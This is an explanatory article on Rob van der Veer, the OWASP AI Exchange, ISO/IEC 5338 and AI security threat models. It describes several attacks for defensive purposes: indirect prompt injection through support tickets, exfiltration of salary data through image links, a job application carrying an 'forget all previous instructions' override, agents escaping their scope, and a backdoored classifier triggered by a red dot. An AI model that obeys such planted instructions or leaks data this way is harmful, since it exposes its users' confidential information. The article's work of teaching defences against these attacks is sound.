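# Rob van der Veer on AI security standards and the OWASP AI Exchange

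## Van der Veer's career and the origin of the AI Exchange

Rob van der Veer is a Dutch software and AI specialist who works on AI security, the protection of AI systems against people who want to steal, disable or manipulate them. He is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group (SIG), an Amsterdam company that assesses the quality and security of other organisations' software. In 2022 he founded the AI Exchange, at first under another name, as a free online guide to threats to AI systems and the measures against them. He also led the writing of ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, and is an elected co-editor of prEN 18282, the draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems.

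Van der Veer matters to the field chiefly because he works on both open guidance and formal standards committees. The AI Exchange belongs to OWASP, a volunteer organisation that publishes its guidance for free. ISO/IEC 5338 and the European draft prEN 18282 come from formal standards bodies, and companies may one day use prEN 18282 to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, text from the Exchange has already gone into prEN 18282 and into ISO/IEC 27090, on AI security.

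### Career

Much of the public record of van der Veer's career consists of short biographies for conferences, employers and training companies, which their subjects usually supply. OWASP's *Rob van der Veer*, a speaker profile from 2024, says he has been building AI businesses since 1992 as an engineer, researcher and CEO. Software Improvement Group's *Rob van der Veer* lists nine years in CEO roles. An older biography, in OWASP SAMM's *OpenCRE and the art of performing SAMM assessments*, goes back to "hacking into the British RAF in 1986" and mentions AI systems he built for national security.

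These biographies do not name the companies he ran, but a Dutch trade magazine article may identify one. *Politiekorps voorspelt incidenten via datamining* ("Police force predicts incidents through data mining"; Hoeffnagel, 2009) quotes a Rob van der Veer, then director of Sentient, which developed the data-mining package DataDetective. Police in Amsterdam and in six regions in the south of the Netherlands used the package, which could map types of crime by date, time and weather and compare a new case with old ones to find possible suspects. The name, country, field and period all fit, but the article does not confirm that this van der Veer is the founder of the AI Exchange.

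SIG analyses the code of its clients' systems and rates it against a large database of other software. Van der Veer set up two specialised advisory groups there, one for security and privacy and one for AI. Biographies from 2023 and 2024 list his title as principal consultant or senior director. By 2025 he was Chief AI Officer, a title he still holds.

Van der Veer also worked on standards during this time. When The Application Security Podcast interviewed him in February 2023, he was already leading the writing group for ISO/IEC 5338 and taking part in projects for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. He co-led the OWASP project behind OpenCRE, a catalogue that links the requirements of different security standards.

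### OWASP, standards bodies and the basic vocabulary

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers publish free guidance and tools for software security. It has more than 250 local chapters and tens of thousands of members, according to the SANS Institute's *SANS and OWASP Join Forces to Standardize AI Security Controls* (2025). Anyone can take part, and its guidance is voluntary.

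Formal standards bodies work through national organisations, which send experts to the drafting groups and vote on the result. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) operate worldwide and issue their information technology standards jointly, under the prefix "ISO/IEC". CEN and CENELEC are the European equivalents. Formal standards are voluntary too, but contracts and regulators often refer to them, and EU law attaches a legal advantage to some of the European ones. The bodies hold copyright in the finished texts and usually sell them. A formal standard takes years to produce but has more authority than an OWASP guide, which a security engineer can read and correct in the same afternoon.

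Both kinds of text use the same few terms. In a bank's fraud-detection system, the model is an *asset*, something an attacker may want to steal, alter or disable, and so are its training data and the transactions it examines. A *threat* is a way to harm an asset, such as structuring a series of payments so that the model classifies them as normal. A threat becomes a *risk* when it can happen in a particular system and would do damage there. In an example from an early version of the OWASP guide, attackers can sometimes work out which individuals appear in a model's training data, but an organisation whose training data contain no individuals can rule out that threat. A *control* is a technical or organisational measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful, such as a human check on large payments.

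"Security" in the AI Exchange covers unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification (including manipulation of a model's behaviour) and destruction. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Exchange Charter* limits the subject to threats *to* AI systems. Harm done *by* an AI system is included indirectly, when an attack has changed the system's behaviour or availability.

### From guide to flagship project

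The project began in October 2022 as the AI Security and Privacy Guide. Van der Veer presented it in February 2023 at an OWASP conference in Dublin. A year after its start, it became the AI Exchange, a name meant to stress worldwide collaboration.

SIG announced the new name in a press release that Security-Insider (2023) published on 24 October 2023. In the release, *Advancing AI Security Together*, SIG names its own threat model as the basis of the project and invites professionals everywhere to improve it on GitHub, a website where programmers store and edit shared files. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *Connect with us*, SIG "donated the initial framework of AI threats and controls". The open guide thus grew out of material from SIG, where van der Veer worked.

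In the hurried first months, contributors worked partly in GitHub and partly in a Word document, and the front page carried an urgent request for help because committees for the AI Act wanted input by mid-December. The stated aim then was "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", and the charter still has that wording. The project's current overview gives a bolder aim of "effectively and informally making the AI Exchange the standard in AI security". The AI Exchange is informal in that no national delegations have voted on it, and its authority depends on who writes it and who chooses to use it.

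In March 2025 OWASP made the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project flagship projects, announcing the latter's promotion on 27 March (OWASP, 2025). The GenAI Security Project grew out of a well-known list of the ten worst risks of large language models. It publishes a collection of documents on generative AI, whereas the AI Exchange is a single text on all types of AI, including older statistical models and rule-based systems.

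The AI Exchange's flagship status shows that OWASP's board considers the project important, which is also the reason the project gives for it, but does not show that a committee examined the text. Springett (2025), in *Flagship status for two AI projects*, wrote to OWASP's project committee on 25 February as vice chair of the foundation's board and asked it to review both projects. His message still listed the AI Exchange as an "Incubator" project, the first of the maturity levels, which continue through lab to production. After a committee meeting, Björn Kimminich replied that flagship status has no connection with these levels. He wrote that the board alone decides, because strategic or political factors play a part and the committee has no insight into them. Springett objected that the committee's charter provides for such a review, and said he would put a motion to the board himself.

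### Editing, authorship and licence

Every page of the AI Exchange has an "Edit page" link to the files on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change or report an error. Readers can also discuss the content in a public chat channel. The project screens people who want to become authors, and those it accepts work in a closed channel. Van der Veer is lead editor and runs the project with Aruneesh Salhotra, who handles collaboration and fundraising, and Behnaz Karimi, who leads the work on testing.

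The author group has over 170 members. OWASP AI Exchange names 83 people from 25 countries in its "hall of fame" and notes what each of them did. More than half of the author group must therefore be missing from the list, though the project invites anyone it has overlooked to add an entry. Some of those listed wrote whole sections on testing or on attacks against machine-learning models, while others corrected the text. Seventeen entries mention a review of the European draft standard in the summer of 2026. The listed contributors' employers include Accenture, IBM, OpenAI, the Fraunhofer institute, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and several firms that sell AI security products.

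The guide has grown from 200 pages in July 2025, according to SANS, to 383 now, according to the home page of OWASP's *AI Exchange*. The charter requires one coherent publication, so the guide needs a lead editor to keep terms consistent and remove overlap between the many contributions.

The AI Exchange uses the CC0 licence, under which authors give up their copyright. Anyone may copy, change or sell the text without permission and without naming the source, though the project asks for a credit where possible. This helps standards committees, which can adopt passages without negotiating rights. Any company can also build a commercial product on the guide.

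### Sponsors, SANS and the EXIN certificate

The project has three sponsors, all of which do business in the field the guide describes. OWASP AI Exchange lists the gold sponsor as "Straker", apparently the security company Straiker. The silver sponsors are Casco, which tests AI applications, and AI Security Academy, which trains people to secure them. One credited contributor works for Straiker and took part in the review of the European draft.

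The project's contribution rules forbid promoting commercial tools and companies, and they require contributors to disclose any tie to a tool or article they cite. Yet the project promises sponsors, among other benefits, participation in developing guidelines, standards and regulations. Since anyone may contribute for free, it is unclear what sponsors gain from this, and the promise fits poorly with the project's claim to independence.

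SANS Institute, a large American provider of cybersecurity training, became a partner of the AI Exchange on 1 July 2025. The two organisations agreed to merge the AI Exchange's content with SANS's AI security guidelines into one set of controls, release the results openly and use them in SANS courses. Van der Veer is a contributing author to a later edition of those guidelines, *Critical AI Security Guidelines, v1.3* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025). On 21 April 2026 the partners brought together the US standards institute NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and other publishers of AI security guidance in Arlington, Virginia. The participants formed a group called MOSAIC to agree on common definitions and share their plans. "Our job here is not to build another framework", van der Veer said in SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce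 Fragmentation* (2026). SANS has an evident interest in this work because the partnership supplies material for the courses it sells.

His own employer has a more direct interest. EXIN, a company in Utrecht that sets exams for IT professionals, launched an AI Security Professional certificate on 3 September 2026. EXIN's *Who in your organization is qualified to secure your AI?* (2026) presents the AI Exchange as the body of knowledge behind the exam and van der Veer as the developer of the courseware. EXIN's *Biography + Headshot* adds that he contributed to the exam. Candidates answer 40 questions in 90 minutes and need 65% to pass.

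SIG owns the exam company EXIN. Software Improvement Group (2021) announced the purchase on 1 July 2021, and EXIN's *Boosting Careers for 40 Years* describes EXIN as "Proudly part of SIG". The press release for the certificate describes both companies but does not mention the ownership. In it, EXIN calls itself an independent authority and describes the certificate as "independently developed", but *The AI security certification the market will ask for*, on EXIN's sales site, describes it as "Jointly developed with SIG". The release states that OWASP does not endorse certification providers. EXIN built the exam with the AI Exchange team's awareness.

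SIG therefore stands to earn money from an exam on a guide whose lead editor is SIG's Chief AI Officer. The exam gains value as the guide's influence on formal standards grows, and van der Veer co-edits one of those standards. EXIN uses this connection in its marketing. Its comparison with rival certificates lists "co-editor of the Act's security standard" as a selling point, and EXIN's *The AI Security Certification that the market will ask for* advertises courseware by "the person who wrote the standard it is based on". The latter description is wrong because the AI Exchange is not a formal standard and dozens of people wrote it.

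An interest of this kind does not prove bias. The text is public, and a rival exam company could use all of it under the CC0 licence. A rival could not copy van der Veer's position on the European committee, though, and the interest deserves the most attention there.

### Talks and writing

Van der Veer communicates his views mostly by speaking. Sessionize's speaker profile *Rob van der Veer* reports over 300 engagements. OWASP AI Exchange lists podcasts and webinars from 2023 and early 2024, including an interview called "Treat AI as software", the thesis behind much of his work. He discussed the international standards in ITSPmagazine's *Leaning in on ISO 5338, ISO 27090/27091, and the OWASP AI Exchange*, and presented the AI Exchange at OWASP's conference in Vienna in June 2026. He also teaches in a programme for chief AI officers at the Abu Dhabi School of Management, according to SANS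 Institute's *Rob van der Veer*.

Apart from the standards, he has published largely through SIG, including a guide for organisations that want to start using AI. He also co-wrote a children's book about AI, *Luna and the magic AI paintbrush*.

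## How the AI Exchange classifies threats and chooses controls

The AI Exchange consists mainly of a catalogue of threats, a catalogue of controls, and a series of questions that help a team identify which threats and controls matter for its system. The catalogues cover the assets that AI adds to ordinary IT, such as training data, a model's parameters or the text users type into a chatbot. The customer database behind the chatbot also needs protection, but general security guidance already covers databases. The AI Exchange therefore advises organisations to treat it as an extension of their existing security programme.

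### Threats by place and by goal

The AI Exchange first classifies threats by where the attack occurs. Development-time threats arise while a team collects data and trains a model, or obtains a model from elsewhere. In data poisoning, for example, an attacker tampers with training data to change the model's behaviour. Input threats come from people who send input to the finished model and read its output. They include evasion (crafting input data to make a model decide wrongly) and prompt injection (manipulating a generative model with instructions). The remaining threats reach the running system by some other route, for example when an intruder copies users' prompts from a server's log.

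The AI Exchange groups attackers' goals into disclosure, deception and disruption, which lead to six impacts. The first three are disclosure of the training and test data, of the model as intellectual property, and of the input. Input includes "augmentation data", the text that a system adds to a user's question, such as retrieved documents or standing instructions. The fourth impact is deception, which makes the model behave in ways its owner does not want, and the fifth is disruption, which makes the model unavailable or useless. The sixth is damage to assets that are not specific to AI, as when a chatbot's answer carries malicious code into a website.

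Place and goal vary independently. An attacker who wants to know whose records are in a training set can break into the database during development. The attacker can also wait until the model is in use, feed it a particular person's data and study the details of the output, which sometimes reveal whether that person was in the set ("membership inference"). Encrypting the database stops only the break-in. An attack can also span several places. Someone might steal a model from a development environment, test manipulated inputs on the copy unobserved until one works, and then send it to the real system.

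The AI security matrix puts these distinctions into one table of 18 rows. Each row pairs an asset and a type of damage with the place where the attacker gets in. The types of damage are the traditional ones in security: loss of confidentiality, of integrity (someone has tampered with the asset) and of availability. Four of the rows, with an example of each, look like this:

| Asset and damage | Place of attack | Threat | Example |
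|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour: integrity | Running system, through model input | Evasion | A spammer adds words to a message so that the filter lets it pass |
| Model behaviour: integrity | Development environment | Data poisoning | An intruder plants false samples in the training database |
| Model: confidentiality | Running system, through model input | Model theft | A competitor sends many queries and trains a copy on the answers |
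| Input data: confidentiality | Running system, any IT component | Input leak | An outsider reads prompts in a supplier's logs |

Seven of the 18 rows concern the integrity of the model's behaviour. Three cover model theft, because an attacker can also copy the model file from the deployed system or from the developers' computers. Other parts of the guide treat manipulation and leakage of augmentation data as separate threats, but the clickable version of the matrix has no row for this data, so a team using only the matrix would miss them.

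### Four groups of controls

The AI Exchange describes more than 50 controls and sorts them into four groups. The first, *manage*, extends what a security department already does. The organisation adds AI to its policies and training, checks the suppliers of data and models, and applies conventional security, such as encryption and access control, to the new assets. The second group makes the model itself more resilient. Data scientists do this work, for instance by including manipulated examples in the training data so that the model learns to handle them correctly.

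*Watch* covers filters on input and output, limits on the number of queries, and monitoring of how people use the system. *Limit* covers ways to reduce the damage when all other controls have failed. An organisation can keep sensitive data away from the model, restrict what the model may do, and have a person approve important actions. An earlier version of the OWASP AI Exchange overview justifies these measures with "zero model trust", the principle that a designer should assume someone can mislead the model or make it leak data. The groups overlap a little, since continuous validation and bias testing appear under both resilience and limitation. For an organisation that does not train its own models, most of the necessary controls are conventional ones.

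The "periodic table of AI security" connects the two catalogues. Like the matrix, it arranges threats by asset, impact and attack surface, and it lists the controls against each one, with links to the full descriptions. General governance controls apply to every threat. A shorter companion table lists controls for seven broad risk areas. For manipulated model behaviour, these include adversarial training, input filters, human oversight and restricted permissions.

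Such a table shows which controls are relevant to a threat, but not how much they reduce the risk. Two filters against prompt injection may be listed under the same heading even if one stops most attacks and the other stops very few. The AI Exchange does warn that many controls are expensive and can make a model less accurate, and that changes to the training process can have unintended effects elsewhere. It recommends trying out settings in a simulation, such as how much noise to add to input, and adjusting them in production. It also acknowledges a "validation gap" for AI agents, because methods for testing their security are still developing. A team still has to get figures on effectiveness from its own tests or from the research literature.

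There are few outside assessments of the framework. The newsletter Resilient Cyber called the AI Exchange "an incredible resource" and described its threats and controls, but did not test them. A systematic comparison with the main alternatives would help, including MITRE ATLAS (a public knowledge base of techniques for attacking AI systems) and NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The AI Exchange made it a priority to complete a mapping to both, co-led by van der Veer, before the summer of 2026. The current overview still lists the mapping as planned work, although it already refers to a list published in August. It does include a mapping to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. Such mappings can expose gaps in coverage, but they do not show whether the controls work.

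### The decision tree in use

The matrix and the periodic table contain far more than any one system needs, so the AI Exchange provides a decision tree to narrow them down. A team first works out which threats apply in theory, then asks whether each would do real harm.

A company might have an assistant that answers employees' questions about the company, using a language model hosted by a supplier. Before each answer, the system searches internal documents and inserts the relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The documents include support tickets, so customers can write text that later enters the prompt.

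Because the model is generative, it is exposed to direct prompt injection by the user and indirect prompt injection through instructions hidden in a document. The supplier trains and runs the model, so protection against a manipulated model depends mostly on choosing a trustworthy supplier, and according to the AI Exchange, suppliers disclose little about their security. Attackers could also alter the retrieved documents, steal them from the search index, or get the model to reveal them in an answer. The prompts could leak, because a hosted model has to read them unencrypted. The assistant's answers could contain malicious code or links, and someone could overload the model or run up a large bill.

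Other threats do not apply. The assistant does not classify anything, so evasion is not a concern, and the company has no training data or model of its own to steal.

The team then considers what harm a threat could do. The guide includes an unsigned first-person remark about "many cases of protections in place for threats that effectively don't matter". Suppose the company worries only about data leaking to outsiders. A customer could submit a ticket with a hidden instruction to look up salaries, and the model might obey. But if the system cannot send data out, only the employee who asked the question sees the salaries. The AI Exchange concludes that indirect prompt injection then remains theoretical and that the company does not have to treat the risk.

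This conclusion depends heavily on its premises. A company that also cares about correct answers cannot ignore the threat, because the same ticket could make the assistant give an employee false payment details. The condition "no means of sending data out" is also stricter than it sounds. If the chat window loads images from the internet, a manipulated model can produce a link to an image on the attacker's server and put the salaries in the web address. The employee's browser then sends the salaries to that server when it requests the image. The AI Exchange describes this route and points out that a RAG system can leak data this way even if it cannot take any actions.

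Now the company gives the assistant an e-mail tool. An outsider can get text into the model, the model can reach sensitive data, and it can send that data out. The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and the AI Exchange has adopted the term. Each of the three abilities is useful by itself, so a company can easily add the last one without noticing that the assistant now has all three.

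The company can weaken each condition. It can separate untrusted text from instructions in the prompt ("input segregation") and scan input and output for manipulation. It can apply the original documents' access rights to the search index, which RAG systems rarely do, so that the assistant retrieves only what the employee may read. For the e-mail tool, the main control is "least model privilege", which means giving the model only the permissions its task requires. The tool might accept only internal addresses, or an employee might have to approve each message. The surrounding software has to enforce these limits, because an attacker who can manipulate the model can also make it ignore a rule in its prompt.

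Such limits are forms of blast radius control, which reduces the harm a manipulated model can do. The AI Exchange considers them critical because it assumes that some prompt injections will get past the model's training and the filters. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately. Language models receive both as one stream of text, so any retrieved document can act as an instruction. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told the software security firm ReversingLabs that every countermeasure therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero". Filters are still worth having, but a company should not give a model dangerous permissions because it trusts a filter.

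The example is also relevant to the complaint that the framework is too large for small teams. The tree rules out many threats, but nine remain for a fairly ordinary product, and the team must still assign responsibilities, check the supplier and decide which remaining risks to accept. The AI Exchange offers a chatbot that interviews users about their system and builds the threat model for them. OWASP's *General controls* also describes a "bare minimum start", which is to list current and planned uses of AI, analyse the risks and decide who handles them. Analysing the risks is the difficult step. A small team can do it without reading the whole guide, but it needs someone who understands how its system handles data.

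### Are generative and agentic AI a separate problem?

The e-mail assistant is a simple agent, and the decision tree covered it without a special category. The AI Exchange concludes from cases like this that generative AI is "not that different" from other AI in terms of threats, although some risks are much higher and others lower. Prompt injection is new, and users now put company secrets into prompts, but membership inference matters less than for smaller predictive models.

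The guide likewise describes agentic AI as a matter of degree. A camera that recognises people and opens a door is mildly agentic, while a system that plans, runs in a loop and acts without human intervention is very agentic. In each case the team should ask what untrusted data comes in, what actions the model can trigger and what harm those actions could do. This way, a team does not need a new framework each time the industry adopts a new name for its products.

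The guide's growth is some evidence against this view. An earlier overview covered agents in a few paragraphs. The current one adds attacks on an agent's stored memory, agents that escape their assigned scope, and forged messages between agents. It lists "agent message structure manipulation" as a threat, which has no equivalent in a credit-scoring model. This threat can be classed as another attack on the integrity of model behaviour, but the classification is then less informative.

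A more practical difficulty is that the decision tree relies on a team knowing what its system can do. The AI Exchange accepts that nobody can list in advance every workflow of an agent that chains many tools together. A team can easily tell whether an assistant with one e-mail tool can send data out, but may be unable to tell for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. The AI Exchange responds with the same controls as before, which are denial by default, isolated environments and monitoring during operation. Here they also have to make up for an incomplete threat analysis.

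### Comparison with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

The best-known alternative is OWASP's own Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of language-model risks. The GenAI Security Project grew out of this list, and the third edition appeared in August 2026. OWASP (2026) names Steve Wilson of the security company Exabeam as the list's founder, and *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) names Wilson and Rock Lambros as co-leaders of the new edition. Neither source mentions van der Veer, though hundreds of people contributed.

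| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Closest match in the AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Direct and indirect prompt injection |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Disclosure in output |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Too few limits on the model (a missing control) |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Data and model poisoning |
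| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | AI resource exhaustion |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Model error, outside security unless an attacker causes it |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leak of augmentation data |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Manipulation or leak of augmentation data |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Conventional injection in output |

All ten risks have a place in the AI Exchange, which supports its claim that language models need no separate threat landscape. The match is loosest for excessive agency and misinformation. Excessive agency means that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, which can cause damage even when the model just makes a mistake. The threats in the AI Exchange's catalogue involve an attacker, so the AI Exchange deals with both risks mainly through the controls that limit a model's behaviour. A team that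 looked only at the threats could underestimate the risk of accidents.

The 2026 edition is the first to use incident data in the ranking. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm done by AI. Automatic classifiers identified 6,639 with enough detail to sort by risk. The incident data made up a quarter of the final ranking, and a vote among practitioners made up three quarters. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because they want the list to express a consensus, and because one unusual year of incidents could otherwise distort it.

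The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. The project says this is because "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat, and the incident data cannot show which explanation is right. Misinformation is the opposite case, with many incidents and few votes.

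Votes and incidents agreed on excessive agency, which moved from sixth to third place. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, called it the risk on which the two agree most clearly. The rise fits the spread of agents with access to tools and files. However, the method changed at the same time, so the three-place rise does not measure how much the danger has grown.

Wilson's advice for dealing with it is close to the AI Exchange's. Constantin reports that Wilson recommends read-only tools, requests that run under the user's own limited permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with this emphasis on restriction. He told ReversingLabs that an agent with little freedom cannot find and repair its own weaknesses, and that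 nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it differs on every run. His second point is correct, but it also supports limiting permissions, because a mail tool that accepts only internal addresses stops an agent from emailing outsiders even if nobody foresaw the attempt.

The AI Exchange mainly criticizes the Top 10 as incomplete. Its comparison marks the leaking of input as "not covered", although prompts often contain confidential documents and usually go to an outside supplier. That is slightly too harsh, because Infosecurity Magazine's summary of sensitive information disclosure includes cases in which users enter confidential data and the model later reveals it to others. The objection does hold for interception on the way to the supplier and theft from the supplier's logs, which the summary does not mention. The omission is also deliberate, as the AI Exchange acknowledges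 when it recommends the Top 10 for quick awareness and its own guide for securing a particular system.

A short list also sets priorities, an advantage that the AI Exchange mentions less. The AI Exchange leaves the ranking of threats to each team's own risk analysis. A developer with an hour to spare can read ten entries and learn that a model's permissions deserve attention before its output format. The 2026 edition had more than 10,000 downloads in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP, and many of those readers will never draw up a threat model. The list would have flagged prompt injection and excessive agency for the company with the e-mail assistant, but it would not have shown that the danger came from combining them with access to the salary files.

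## ISO/IEC 5338 and the argument that AI is software

The AI Exchange applies the same questions to language models and agents as to other AI because van der Veer believes that AI is software and that organisations should build and protect it as software. He explained this view at length on 28 June 2024, in the opening keynote of an OWASP conference in Lisbon. ISO/IEC 5338 applies this view to the whole life of an AI system, from the first idea to disposal.

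### The argument

In *AI is just software*, Van der Veer (2024) presents the idea in his title as both reassuring and alarming. It is reassuring because AI needs teams, a life cycle, testing, documentation and security management, which organisations already know. But people have a poor record of producing good software, so AI will have the usual defects. He expects more of them in AI than in other software because its builders often skip practices that other programmers take for granted.

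Data scientists usually start by writing code quickly to find out whether a model works, and once it does they have little reason to tidy up. The company then puts this experimental code into production, where other people have to understand, change and secure it. "It's almost like AI teams work in a separate room without rules", van der Veer said in *AI Security*, an interview for the security company Escape.

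In the keynote, Van der Veer admitted that he and his colleagues had also "made a bit of a mess" in the 1990s, and that some projects failed because they became too complex. He also showed systems they had built for the Dutch police to predict common crimes, which makes it more likely that he is the Sentient director in the 2009 trade magazine article.

From this he concludes that organisations should add AI to their existing risk management, application inventory, staff training and penetration tests (in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses). He also thinks data scientists and software engineers should work in mixed teams. He wants code quality measured frequently, but would not force AI teams to fix every violation, and he accepts a lower standard for early experiments. The American cybersecurity agency CISA took a similar position in 2023, when it argued that AI is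 a kind of software and that its makers should build in security from the start.

The advice makes sense for conventional attacks, since an AI system is as vulnerable to password guessing as any other system. A separate AI security department would have to duplicate the existing department's protection against such attacks or ask that department for it.

### The SIG benchmark

Van der Veer's evidence of poor engineering comes mainly from his employer, Software Improvement Group (SIG). SIG rates the maintainability of software, or how easily programmers can change it, from one to five stars. By 2023 it had measured more than 12,000 business systems over 14 years. Van der Veer and Asma Oualmakran, who wrote the AI chapter of SIG's *Through the SIG Looking Glass* (2023), selected systems centered on statistical analysis or machine learning, which they identified by documentation and by technologies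 such as R and TensorFlow.

Of these systems, 73% scored below the benchmark average. Their mean rating was 2.7 stars, against a market average of 3.0. The main problem was long blocks of code, where AI systems ranked on average in the bottom 5% of the industry. Test code made up 1.5% of the code in a typical AI system, compared with 43% in the benchmark as a whole.

The chapter uses an invented example to show why missing tests matter. A model predicts drink sales from the weather and is right 80% of the time, so the team is satisfied. But a bug in the data preparation sets every temperature to zero, and without that bug the model would be right 95% of the time. Testing the whole model does not reveal the bug, but a small test of the code that reads the temperature would.

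The comparison has weaknesses. The chapter does not give the number of AI systems, and its "AI/big data" category can include statistical software without any learning model. Some of the gap may also come from the programming language. Most of the work in such systems is data preparation, which often uses the database language SQL, and systems written mainly in database languages average only 2.45 stars in the same report. Programmers make more mistakes in code they cannot follow, but the rating measures maintainability and does not count vulnerabilities.

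Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, between more than 300 AI systems and conventional systems of similar size in similar languages. It reports that 72% of the AI systems fall short of the recommended 3.5 stars, but also that 86% of all code falls below the recommended level. These figures are not directly comparable, since the first is a share of systems and the second a share of code, but the 72% does not prove that AI systems are worse than others. SIG has also changed how it selects AI systems. It now counts any system in which its scanner finds a single AI technology, such as a call to a language model, so the similar percentages from 2023 and 2026 do not show that quality has stood still.

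SIG also sells a remedy for the problem it describes. Software Improvement Group's *How to avoid an AI crisis* (2024) presents the 2023 figures and then offers assessments against the benchmark, and Siemens lists a SIG scan with "ISO 5338" in its name. Outside the company, Recupito et al. (2024) lend SIG some support, describing the integration of learning modules into larger systems as "often challenging and a source of quality concerns". They agree with SIG about the kind of problem, though not necessarily about its size.

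### What ISO/IEC 5338 contains

ISO/IEC published the standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, on 20 December 2023. It builds on two general standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems of any kind. It covers both machine learning and "heuristic" systems, in which people write down the knowledge a model uses.

ISO/IEC 5338 has 33 processes, such as risk management, design and maintenance. Some are identical to those in the general standards. Others are modified versions, with notes on what is particular to AI. Only three are new:

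- knowledge acquisition, which means collecting expert knowledge and putting it into a form the system can use
- AI data engineering, which includes collecting, labelling and preparing data
- continuous validation, which means checking a model for as long as it is in use

The modifications are mostly practical. On a slide in his February 2024 talk *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, van der Veer (2024) noted that an organisation should keep an inventory of its models, plan for the role of data scientist and consider destroying data when it retires a system. One change matters particularly for security, which is that data scientists need real records to train a model, whereas ordinary programmers can test their work with invented or anonymous ones. Attackers can therefore steal or poison valuable data in the development environment. Van der Veer told Escape that this calls for some separation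 of roles. If one group prepares the data and another trains the model, the second group can check for tampering by the first.

Model training, perhaps the activity that differs most from ordinary programming, has no process of its own. Van der Veer (2024) explains in *ISO 5338 AI systems standard* that it "perfectly fits" into implementation, the existing process in which programmers write code. A company that already follows the software standard can therefore keep its procedures and add the notes on AI. The drawback is that a reader looking for what is new about AI has to search for much of it inside familiar processes.

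It is hard to tell how widely organisations use ISO/IEC 5338. It is not a certification scheme, so there is no register of certified companies. The standard is for the teams that build and run AI systems, while a related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers managing AI across an organisation.

### Continuous validation of a fraud model

Suppose a bank trains a fraud model on last year's payments. In tests on new payments, the model catches 80% of frauds. Fraudsters notice that the bank blocks large transfers to new accounts, so they switch to small transfers to older accounts. Six months later the model catches only 55% of frauds, although nobody has changed the code and all the ordinary software tests still pass.

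The final draft of ISO/IEC 5338 distinguishes data drift from concept drift. Data drift is a change in the input, here the growing number of small transfers. Concept drift is a change in the correct output. Here, a small transfer to an old account used to be almost certainly honest, but now it often isn't.

The bank can measure data drift every day by comparing new payments with the training data. This gives an early warning but also false alarms, since customers change their habits for harmless reasons too, such as Christmas shopping. To measure concept drift, the bank has to know which payments were fraudulent. It may learn this only weeks later, when customers complain or investigators close a case, so the measured accuracy is always somewhat out of date. The bank never learns about frauds that nobody reports.

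When accuracy falls below a limit the bank has set, the team collects recent payments, labels them, retrains the model and tests it again before release. It should keep the old version in case the new one is worse. Retraining also lets fraudsters influence the model, because they produce some of the new data. Unreported frauds enter the training set labelled as honest payments, and the model learns to let similar ones through. This makes a quality process a route for data poisoning, so the team also needs security controls on the data.

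Ordinary software can also become outdated, for instance when a tax rule changes. The final draft acknowledges this and gives measurement as the difference, because a team can track a model's decay by comparing its input and output.

### What "lead author" means

Biographies call van der Veer the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, but the standard's foreword names only the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. A lead author has considerable influence through coordinating the drafting and proposing wording. He cannot decide the contents alone, because national bodies vote on the standard. Voting on the final draft ran from 11 September to 6 November 2023, according to the standard's catalogue entry.

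The Dutch trade publication Computable describes Van der Veer as a member of the working group at NEN, the Dutch standards body. NEN used a framework for machine-learning engineering from Joost Visser, a professor in Leiden, and another for AI engineering from the Software Improvement Group (SIG). SIG thus supplied material for a standard it now uses to assess clients. The blurb for *ISO/IEC 5338*, a short SIG talk by Van der Veer, describes the standard as "led by the Software Improvement Group". SIG's 2026 report uses "co-developed", which fits the committee process better.

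### Where AI differs from ordinary software

SIG's 2026 report recommends treating AI systems as software but also calls them "unlike any software we've worked with before". Both can be true, but the differences between AI and other software matter a great deal for security.

One difference is the mixing of data and instructions, which makes indirect prompt injection possible. In the keynote, van der Veer showed a job application that ended with a request to forget all previous instructions and hire the applicant. He called the problem "impossible to solve". He said input segregation helps to some extent, but the best solution is not to use AI at all for some tasks.

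Tests also provide weaker evidence for AI models than for ordinary programs. One model in the keynote separated huskies from wolves perfectly, but its makers then noticed that it was using the background, because all the wolves in the training pictures stood in snow. Tests cannot prove ordinary programs correct either, but a reviewer can read their code. With a poisoned model, van der Veer said, "There's no code to review". He described a missile that recognises enemy aircraft. An attacker adds pictures of friendly aircraft with a red dot to the training data and labels them as enemies. The model passes its tests because no test picture has a red dot, and the attacker can later make a passenger plane a target by marking it with a red laser dot.

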